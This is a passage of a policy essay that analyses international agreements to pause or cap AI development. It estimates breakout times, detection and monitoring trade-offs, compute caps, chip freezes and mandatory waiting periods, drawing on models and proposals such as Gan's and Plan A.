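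Diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to others, also makes a lasting lead less likely. In Gan's model it closes a little over 10 percent of the gap each month, so copying alone would take about six and a half months to halve a lead. That might be fast enough if a violator needs years to deploy what it has invented, but not if it needs only three months. No one has measured the rate. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how far ahead the leader is and how long the follower would take to catch up. A secret project would also publish nothing, so its rivals might have to steal its work to benefit from it, as China steals the leading American model in *AI 2027*.

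Of these obstacles, the need for physical deployment seems the most dependable against a lead of a few months, because it holds even if the violator keeps its ideas secret and is willing to use its advantage. It would fail if software alone could cripple an opponent, and nobody has good evidence on whether it could. A country whose power grid, communications and weapons are all online has more reason to worry than one that can run them by hand.

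### Breakout time under each standard

The table compares these standards. It assumes that detection takes six months and that the rival stays paused at the first milestone or, where noted, six months past the violator. The times for passing and finishing come from Gan's model. The last two rows add a rough allowance for deployment, based on the fast and slow views that Cotra describes.

| What the violator has to do | Breakout time | Response window after six months' detection |
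|---|---|---|
| Pass a rival that started level | Almost none | None |
| Pass a rival that started six months ahead | 12 months, or 4.4 with equal computing power | 6 months, or none |
| Make as much progress as in the first 12 months at full speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Finish the takeoff | 18 months, or 11 with four times the computing power | 12 months, or 5 |
| Disable an opponent without secure nuclear forces | 18 months plus anything from days to years | At least 12 months |
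| Disable an opponent with secure nuclear forces | Probably years after the takeoff, if ever | Probably several years |

The times in the last two rows would be too long if the violator found a way to cripple its opponent before it finished the takeoff. They also overstate how long it would be easy to respond. From month 18 on, the compliant parties would be trying to stop a violator whose AIs were better than their best experts at strategy, hacking and concealment. If they could not stop the violator by then, it would already have a decisive advantage for the purposes of enforcing a cap, even if it took years to use that advantage. Unless the compliant parties had strong reasons to expect otherwise, they would be wise to treat the end of the takeoff as their deadline.

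The choice of standard also determines how long an agreement could last. In Gan's model of two equal countries, an agreement lasts less than six months if a nine-month lead is decisive, about a year if a twelve-month lead is needed, and about 23 months if the violator has to complete the whole takeoff.

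## Why can the window shrink while everyone complies?

Breakout time can fall sharply even while every party complies with an agreement to pause AI, because the parties may keep adding chips during the pause. Suppose two countries stop improving their AI models but keep building data centers to serve their customers. Two years later, their best models are as good as before, and the gap between them is the same size. But each country now has many more chips, so if one of them secretly resumes its research, it will make the same progress in less time than it would have at the start of the pause.

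If the Iran deal had limited the uranium stock and the enrichment level but not the number of centrifuges, Iran could have halved its breakout time by doubling its centrifuges without breaking the deal. Inspectors weighing its uranium would have noticed no change.

### The "dry tinder" argument

In a July 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson raised this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Plan A would restrain software progress from about 2030, shortly before AI could sharply accelerate its own development, while the world kept building chips. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder. He argues that if the deal broke down, software would advance much faster than if it had never been restrained.

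Plan A projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, making it roughly 100 times as large. One more year at that pace and six slower ones multiply it by about 100 again, so by 2040 it is about 10,000 times as large as in 2030. Under Plan A's rule, ten times as much computing power makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff would therefore be about 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast with the 2033 stock as with the 2030 stock, and about 625 times as fast with the 2040 stock.

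Gan assumes a weaker relation, in which research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so ten times the chips make research only 3.2 times as fast. The table applies both rules to a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power, relative to 2030 | Takeoff under the fivefold rule | Takeoff under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
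| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

The choice of rule matters most in the early years. If detection takes two weeks, a breakdown in 2033 leaves about three weeks to respond under the square-root rule and less than a day under the fivefold rule. By 2040, the takeoff would be over before detection under either rule. The growth of the stock is also uncertain. Plan A gives a range for the slower years, which implies a stock in 2040 between about 2,500 and 40,000 times that of 2030. Under the fivefold rule, a takeoff in 2040 would therefore last between 5 and 37 hours.

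A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that some research takes time however many chips one has. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips allow more experiments in that week, but nobody can learn from them until the week is over. Suppose that chips can't shorten 5 percent of the original year, about 18 days, and that the fivefold rule applies to the rest. The takeoff would then last 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Nobody knows the true share, and a capable AI might find ways around many of the waits, but 14 hours is more of a lower limit than a forecast. Even 19 days would be too short for almost any response that governments have managed in the past.

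More chips also mean more parties that could break out. If the world's stock grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, anyone with 0.01 percent of it in 2040 will have as much computing power as the whole world had in 2030. Each has a reason to break out first if it suspects that another is about to.

How much the acceleration matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If a takeoff in 2030 would almost certainly have been a catastrophe, making it faster adds little harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a rapid takeoff, the agreement could create the danger it was meant to control.

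### Why a constant gap buys less time

Gan works out the mechanism in detail for two countries that pause together for 36 months, with one of them, the follower, six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6 percent of the remaining gap.

The follower's own research depends on its chips, but the second term, diffusion from the leader, doesn't. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, so by the square-root rule, the follower's own research at a given level of capability is twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two.

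Catch-up time doesn't halve each year, because diffusion does most of the work at first. A simplified version of the model, in which the speed of the follower's own research stays constant while it catches up, shows this:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ.

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when that research resumes. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. Doubling the speed of the follower's own research halves u, which shortens the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. Doubling the speed again shortens it to about 5.1. In the full model, where the follower's research speeds up as it progresses, catching up takes 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two.

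If inspectors always need six months to establish a violation, the response window is six months at the start of the pause, 2.6 months a year later, and zero after two years. The window closes even though inspections are no slower and the follower is exactly as far behind as it was on the first day. Gan also proves that if the follower's research capacity keeps growing, catch-up time eventually approaches zero, however large the gap.

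A fixed detection standard will therefore eventually fail. For example, detection within a year is just fast enough at the start of the pause. If the follower resumes at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before they detected it.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

The countries could respond to a shorter catch-up time by paying for better monitoring. Gan asks how long they would be willing to keep paying, and starts by assigning each country a value for every outcome.

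| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values are based on assumptions about what each country wants and risks. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries split that 4 equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

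Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a violation was going on. Let w be the time within which a finding is still useful. If the leader can restart immediately, w is simply the follower's catch-up time. The violation then goes undetected for the whole of w with probability e^(−mw). A violator that inspectors catch in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0, and one that they miss gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as this gamble if

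m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Because the catch-up time w is in the denominator, halving it doubles the monitoring needed to deter a violation.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, and each unit of monitoring lowers that payoff by 27, so neither will accept more than m = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. That maximum equals the minimum needed to deter the follower when w is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, enough monitoring to deter it would lower the countries' payoffs by more than they gain from the agreement.

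| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Average wait for a finding | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, a little over halfway through the pause. Inspectors could still deter a violation after that, but the inspections needed would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The agreement therefore ends even though both countries have complied with it.

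The later months are worth having. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause of 12 months that holds lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27, and a pause of 24 months lowers it to 7. (These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower's takeoff also has to run its course, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.)

### What moves the date

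A delay in responding shortens the agreement by more than the length of the delay. The next table shows the last month in which both of Gan's countries would still want the agreement, for different monitoring costs and different delays between a finding and the leader's restart.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | 1 month's delay | 2 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
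| Double | Never | Never | Never |

In the main example, catch-up time falls by about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause, so a leader that needs one extra month to restart has to stop relying on the agreement about four months earlier. The model's range ends at 31.8 months, because by then the scheduled restart would come before a violator could catch up.

The growth rate of computing power also has a large effect. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The length of the takeoff hardly matters, since stretching it from 18 months to 36 delays the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

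Near-equal rivals have less time from the beginning. The follower in the main example is very weak, and its own research is as productive as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. If a stronger follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81 percent, cooperation ends at month 2.5. A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price the agreement can't start. At half the price it can start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

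This result is awkward for Plan A, which would narrow the American lead over China. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20. The plan would also make algorithms public, which would remove much of the remaining lead. However, Gan considers only the threat of restarting the race, whereas Plan A's main threat against a violator is to destroy or disable its chips.

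The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This would make the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, but wouldn't slow a violator. In Gan's simulation, matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The extra inspections would cancel the benefit only if they raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

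### What happens if someone cheats anyway

The countries buy only just enough monitoring to deter a violation, so a violator's chance of success stays at 68 percent throughout the pause. Even if they spent as much from the first day as both countries would accept, a violation would succeed 51 percent of the time.

To keep a violator's chance of success below 10 percent, governments would need m to be at least ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month, at the start of the pause. That is about three and a half times the rate that the countries in the main example will pay for. They would agree to it only if monitoring cost less than a third as much, and the required rate would keep rising as catch-up time fell. Gan's deterrence threshold is therefore a poor guide for anyone who thinks a single successful breakout would be a disaster, or who doubts that every government will calculate its chances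 so carefully.

A successful violator in the main example may not gain much, though. The leader could ignore the violation, restart on schedule at month 36 and still finish its takeoff first, in month 39.6 (see the previous section). The growth in chips that made the violation faster also speeds up the leader. After six doublings, the leader has 64 times its original computing power and does research eight times as fast at any given level of capability. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months at the start of the pause now takes 3.6 months.

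So the shrinking window in the main example is the time available to stop the follower from getting ahead, not from finishing first. A follower that resumed on the first day would be ahead for two years before the leader restarted, and one that resumed later would be ahead for less. It might use that time to attack or to sabotage the leader's data centers, but if it couldn't, the breakout would achieve little. This conclusion also depends on the follower having less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, a follower that resumed on the first day would complete its takeoff in about 20 months by Gan's equations, long before the leader was due to restart.

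### Which inputs are assumed

Catch-up time falls as long as the follower keeps gaining research capacity and neither side's capability changes, which are fairly modest assumptions. The date of month 18.9 depends on many more. Gan chose the values of survival and control, the three risks of catastrophe and the price of monitoring as illustrations, and says that no evidence guides the first two. The follower's lag and its initial catch-up time are guesses too.

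The main example also holds the leader's own breakout time at 12 months throughout the pause. This assumption is generous, because the leader's chips multiply as well. If breakout instead requires as much progress as the leader would have made in 12 months at full speed, the leader's breakout time shrinks too, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and both countries accept every finding at once, which has rarely happened in arms control.

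Changing the assumed risks has an even larger effect. With the AI Futures Project's much higher risks, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible at first, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a takeoff at full speed carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

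Gan's doubling time of six months is close to what Plan A projects for the early 2030s, but too fast for 2035 to 2040, when the plan would pause frontier development altogether. Plan A projects that computing power will grow by roughly 60 percent a year in that period, doubling about every 18 months. Lengthening Gan's timeline in proportion would make cooperation last between four and five years. This rough adjustment suggests that a five-year pause might last nearly its full term if the follower were as weak as the one in the main example. If the follower were nearly equal to the leader, the pause would not start.

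### How better algorithms wear down a cap

A cap on computation becomes less restrictive even if nobody adds a chip, because better algorithms can train an equally good model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, one year after a cap takes effect, a training run at the cap will produce a model that would have needed six times as many operations at the start. After two years, it will produce one that would have needed 36 times as many.

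The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a run within that limit could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations, after about nine months. To keep permitted models from improving, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^23 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. In a little over two and a half years, the cap would have to fall to 10^22, the threshold above which the draft currently requires only approval.

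Algorithmic progress would probably be slower under a strict agreement, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the agreement might also restrict the research itself. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. They imagined a company publishing a harmless-looking improvement that made its model subtly smarter, and rivals copying it before regulators could agree on what had happened. Another commenter thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case most of it might not help a run below the cap. Neither gave a measurement, but their views provide a useful range.

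| Pace of algorithmic progress | What a cap of 10^24 operations permits after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Half as fast | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| A tenth as fast | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

(The figures show how many operations an equally good model would have needed on the day the cap took effect.)

Banning dangerous methods keeps them out of lawful models, but a violator can still use them, and under Plan A they would be public. If the forbidden methods added up to one year of progress at the sixfold rate, adopting them would be like immediately multiplying the violator's chips by six. By the fivefold rule, its takeoff would then be 3.5 times as fast, which would cut the 15 days in 2033 to about four. This assumes that better algorithms speed up a takeoff as much as extra chips do. Gan's model doesn't include a stock of unused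 methods, so in this respect it may understate how fast the window shrinks.

Plan A expresses the hope that compulsory publication will also discourage this research, because a company can't keep a discovery to itself and profit from it. But according to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Publishing a method may also bring its inventors enough prestige to keep them working.

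### Why Plan A would grow hardware anyway

Plan A recognizes the dry tinder problem but still favors progress that comes from more chips. The main reason, according to one reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not. According to a passage from the plan quoted there, a Chinese diversion effort begun a year before the deal could probably obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence. If the lawful stock then grew 100-fold and the secret one didn't grow, the secret share would fall to 0.001 to 0.014 percent.

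A falling share protects the lawful parties only if they use their extra chips to stay ahead. Under Plan A, they would do this by training larger models until the full pause began. A secret project would have to catch up with models that kept improving, and if it relied on published algorithms, it would have far fewer chips to run them on. The same project would be more dangerous in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. In a reply to one commenter, the AI Futures Project described a secret project with 100,000 chips that improves its algorithms 10- or 100-fold over a decade while everyone else makes no progress. By 2040 it might be a few years from automating AI research, with no stronger lawful AI to oppose it.

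The second reason is safety. Developers with plenty of computing power can build very large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read and check, while those with less may turn to smaller, more efficient models that reason in internal numerical codes, or "neuralese." Forethought agrees that readable reasoning is an important advantage, but points out that developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese models safe too. The lawful parties could also use their more capable AIs for safety research during the deal, which would make the delay more useful.

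Chips are also easier to take away than algorithms, which researchers can't be made to forget. In an interview summarized in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Plan A's authors, proposes that the parties destroy the new chips if the deal breaks down. If that worked, the chips would be gone before anyone could use them to break out.

Growing the hardware therefore helps against a violator with a small hidden stock of chips, who would need years to break out. It makes matters worse if a party seizes its own declared data centers for forbidden work, because millions of chips are already running there and by the 2030s the party might need only days. Plan A's choice makes sense if the other parties can reliably disable those data centers within that time, and is very dangerous if they can't.

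The two dangers can also combine. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a secret project with a smarter AI could use it to seize a few percent of the huge lawful clusters, along with the robots and drones the boom had produced. In a world with little hardware, the project would have to build all of that first, and others would probably notice. *Additional research for Plan A* treats the opposite design as worth working out in detail. That design would limit capabilities mainly by limiting computing power, and the paper says it might be easier to enforce.

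## Where must a cap be set to leave time to respond?

A cap leaves time to respond only if the most capable AI it permits is still far from dangerous. Forbidding only models that are dangerous in themselves may not be enough, because a violator that starts from a harmless model may need only weeks to build a dangerous one. The negotiators of the Iran deal chose a breakout time first, then set limits to preserve it. Doing the same for AI means estimating how long detection and response will take, then permitting only models and chips that leave at least that much time.

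In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, the cap must be very low to leave time to respond. An AI model halfway along the index might be safe enough to use, but a violator working at full speed could cover the rest in only three months. The parties would have to stop at 10 percent of the index to leave themselves a year.

### A target of two to three years

Under a proposal published in September 2026, the parties would permit only models and chips from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself with no human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Its author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. The target includes a large margin for error because the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one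 and get four months.

The parties could meet the target by limiting models, chips or both. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of this tradeoff. The next table assumes that the violator cannot add chips, and shows its chip stock relative to the leading project's at the first milestone, when AI fully automates coding.

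| Most capable model permitted | All of those chips | A quarter of them | A sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first milestone | 32 months | 63 months | 127 months |
| 25% of the way through the takeoff | 16 months | 33 months | 65 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 75% | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |

With all the chips, only a cap in the first tenth of the takeoff leaves two years. The parties could permit a model halfway through if they also gave up fifteen of every sixteen chips. Cutting chips is an expensive way to buy time, since a fourfold cut only doubles it. (These times run to the end of the takeoff. The proposal's definition of danger would probably apply earlier, which would make them shorter.)

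The proposal would also let an authority lower the cap after a leak. If someone published a much better algorithm, the authority could order companies to destroy the strongest permitted model. If someone released a model above the cap, the authority could reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. Suppose the cap is at 25 percent, with all the chips, and someone releases a model at 50 percent. Breakout time falls from 16 months to 8. To restore it, everyone would quickly have to give up nearly four-fifths of their chips while those chips were serving paying customers.

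### Can anyone estimate breakout time well enough?

A target breakout time of three years with a floor of one year leaves room for a threefold error. That margin covers some of the uncertainty. For example, cutting a project's chips to a tenth might slow its takeoff about sixfold, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the parties relied on such a cut to stretch a six-month breakout to three years, the actual breakout time could be anywhere from 21 months to four years.

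But nobody can measure how far through a takeoff a model is, and in the table a model that is really at 50 percent leaves half as much time as one at 25 percent. Errors in the two estimates also multiply, so if both reduced the time left, the 21 months would shrink to about 10, which is below the floor. Forecasts of AI progress have also moved by years between versions. I would treat a breakout estimate for AI as accurate to within a factor of three at best, so the proposal's margin looks like a minimum.

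The parties could at least keep correcting the estimate. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would test newly trained models that stay within the limits, to see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces.

### Would anyone give up existing models?

In September, the proposal's author thought companies were only one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. Breakout time would then already be at or below the two-year target, so the author suggested destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 by deleting their weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. But anyone can download the weights of some other models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders, and deletion can't set a violator back further than that. Deletion would therefore raise breakout time to 18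 to 32 months at most, which might miss the target unless the parties also cut chips. Engineers would also remember how they built the deleted models and would probably be quicker the second time.

Governments have destroyed valuable weapons under agreements before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. Inspectors can watch a shipyard break up a battleship, but nobody can prove that a rival has kept no copy of a model file. A party that honestly deleted its best model would therefore depend on trust for much of its breakout time. Chips are better to give up because inspectors can count them.

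Scher and colleagues' draft lets existing models keep running but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations, because many are already public and nobody could recall them.

### How much time do limits on computation leave?

Scher and colleagues chose their limits partly by calculating how long an unmonitored cluster would take to reach them. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, 16 H100-equivalents, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The limit on further training of older models, 10^23 operations, leaves less time to respond than the ban, since the same cluster would reach it in about ten weeks.

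The next table extends the calculation to larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, which both set the ban at 10^27 operations instead.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Could outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Very unlikely | 4 months | 320 years |
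| 1,000 | With difficulty | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre would ban those above about 100,000. Both proposals forbid training runs of the same size, but the largest lawful cluster would need three years to reach that size under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and four months under Aguirre's.

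A violator could pass the ban's limit well before breaking out. A run of 10^24 operations is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, so a violator that passed that limit would still have most of its training left to do. If the limit were 10^27, a violator that passed it might have much less left. Scher and colleagues set their ban low because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous.

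The draft's weak point is that it lets declared data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents keep running, although the table shows that one could pass the 10^24 limit in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might make breakout time too short. They rely on inspectors inside the buildings and on governments willing to act.

The rule on small clusters would let a violator spread one training run over many sites, each too small to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) addresses this gap by adding a limit on chip memory, so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes must also be registered. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the scheme's cost and forces the violator to set up and maintain five times as many sites. The amendment makes preparation slower and easier to notice, but it adds little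 time to respond once a network is running.

### Where enforcement breaks down

A low cap leaves more time in theory but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips away from forbidden work, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the dangerous amount of computation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail. Monitoring and tracking stay feasible because inspectors can follow each chip from the few plants that make them.

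Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container.

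The figure of 10,000 rests on one open analysis, in which software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are very little evidence. Intelligence agencies may detect more than the software did, but a determined violator may also be harder to find than these data centers, which were not hiding.

The smallest four-month training run that outsiders could expect to detect from the building alone is roughly 10^26 operations, about what ten thousand H100-equivalents can perform in that time. Concealment might raise that figure tenfold. The ban's threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundred to a thousand times lower, so the parties would depend on sales records, chip tracking and informants to enforce it. A mistake in the first count of chips could stay hidden for years.

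The margin between the cap and the size of a dangerous run therefore has to cover both the chips that inspectors miss and the algorithmic progress that makes those chips more useful. Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the older estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the same run will need only 10,000 in about two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, the newer estimate, it will reach that level in 15 months.

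A single invention can also use up much of the margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. To allow for one such invention and two years of threefold annual progress, the parties would need a margin of 7.2 × 9, or about 65. The largest cluster that might stay hidden should therefore have no more than a 65th of the computing power that would be dangerous today. If that cluster has 10,000 H100-equivalents, an agreement has this margin only if it would take at least 650,000 to be dangerous today.

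### Freezing hardware, or removing it

During an ordinary pause, the number of chips keeps growing, which shortens the time available to respond to a breakout. A freeze on the total number of chips would stop that growth. Software would still improve, and researchers disagree about how much a freeze would slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models new algorithms as the result of experiments, which need chips. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizons that METR measures, so horizons that double every four months would instead double every eight. But the model excludes by assumption the case that matters most for breakout, in which AI improves its own software without more chips.

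In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation developers had used to find each of 36 improvements behind two well-known language models. For the improvements that took significant resources, the computation needed doubled every year, which suggests that a freeze would make some discoveries harder. Still, Barnett doubted that caps on computing power alone would be enough. A freeze probably also needs limits on research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

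A freeze looks promising if those limits work. The following estimates start from the 32-month breakout time in the first row of the earlier table and assume that better software helps a violator as much as extra chips do. If algorithms improve at a tenth of the sixfold rate, breakout time falls to about 29 months after one year and 20 after five. If they improve at half the sixfold rate, it falls to 20 months after only one year. If chips quadruple every year, as in Gan's main example, it falls to 16 months after one year even with no progress in software.

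An agreement could go further and remove whatever takes longest to rebuild, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted large, highly visible radars like the one at Krasnoyarsk. Destroying chips alone would not achieve this, because intact plants could replace the destroyed stock within a year or so at the 2025 rate of production. The plants would take longer to replace, and their lithography machines are a narrower bottleneck. ASML makes about 60 of the most advanced machines a year, and only the German company Zeiss can supply their optics.

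Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That is the longest breakout time of any design here, and the only one long enough for nearly all the slow responses to past violations. They did not propose dismantling because it would also end the safe uses of AI. It would make any hidden chips more dangerous too, which is one reason Plan A lets hardware grow.

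### Warning without a cap

Countries that can't agree on a cap might still agree to warn each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could still go ahead with it. Daley calls this weaker than a cap but useful, because it makes a surprise less likely and less harmful.

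Such an agreement adds no breakout time, since it leaves both sides free to approach the dangerous level. It can only shorten the time to detection, and the other side would mainly respond by speeding up its own program. Speeding up may be enough if a small lead gives no lasting advantage. If a lead could be decisive, warning would matter most, but the country in front has no reason to give it to its rival, so an agreement is least likely in that case.

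Companies could provide a narrower form of warning. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and have outside auditors check the reports. Auditors who knew the normal division could notice a sudden shift toward research, which is the fastest way to break out.

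Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would add to these reports a limit on the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their illustration, a company spends 64 percent. They estimate that holding every company to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. The limit would slow companies that comply, but their chips would remain in the same buildings serving customers, and a company could switch them back within hours. The delay therefore would not give anyone a year to respond to a violation.

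### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a company trains a significantly more capable model, it should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun an experiment with a 14-day wait.

Each wait is a small response window built into lawful development. Evaluators can test the new model, and governments can object, before it speeds up research. Two estimates of the effect come from similar models of takeoff:

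| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock's (2026) *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays are short because research continues during a wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only significant ones.

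In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself. Six 14-day waits would delay development by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Past cases suggest what governments could do in such windows. The 14 days in Anthropic's trial match the length of the Cuban crisis, so they leave no spare time even for a response that fast. A 60-day window is slightly too short for the Iran deal's full dispute procedure. A 90-day window would cover that procedure and leave three or four weeks for testing the model and deciding to complain. None of these windows would have covered the year that the Reagan administration took to reach a decision on the Krasnoyarsk radar.

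A company could also ignore a required wait and start using its new model on the first day. Outsiders would know only if they could see what its computers were doing. Lifland argues that enforcing a wait therefore depends on the same audits of computing power as enforcing a cap on research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining a cap on research compute with a required wait before deployment, if politics allows, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run. A fixed wait matters more as progress accelerates. If a new generation takes a year to build, a 60-day wait is a minor delay, but if it takes a month, the wait is twice as long as the build time.

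### When should the parties review the cap, and how should they leave?

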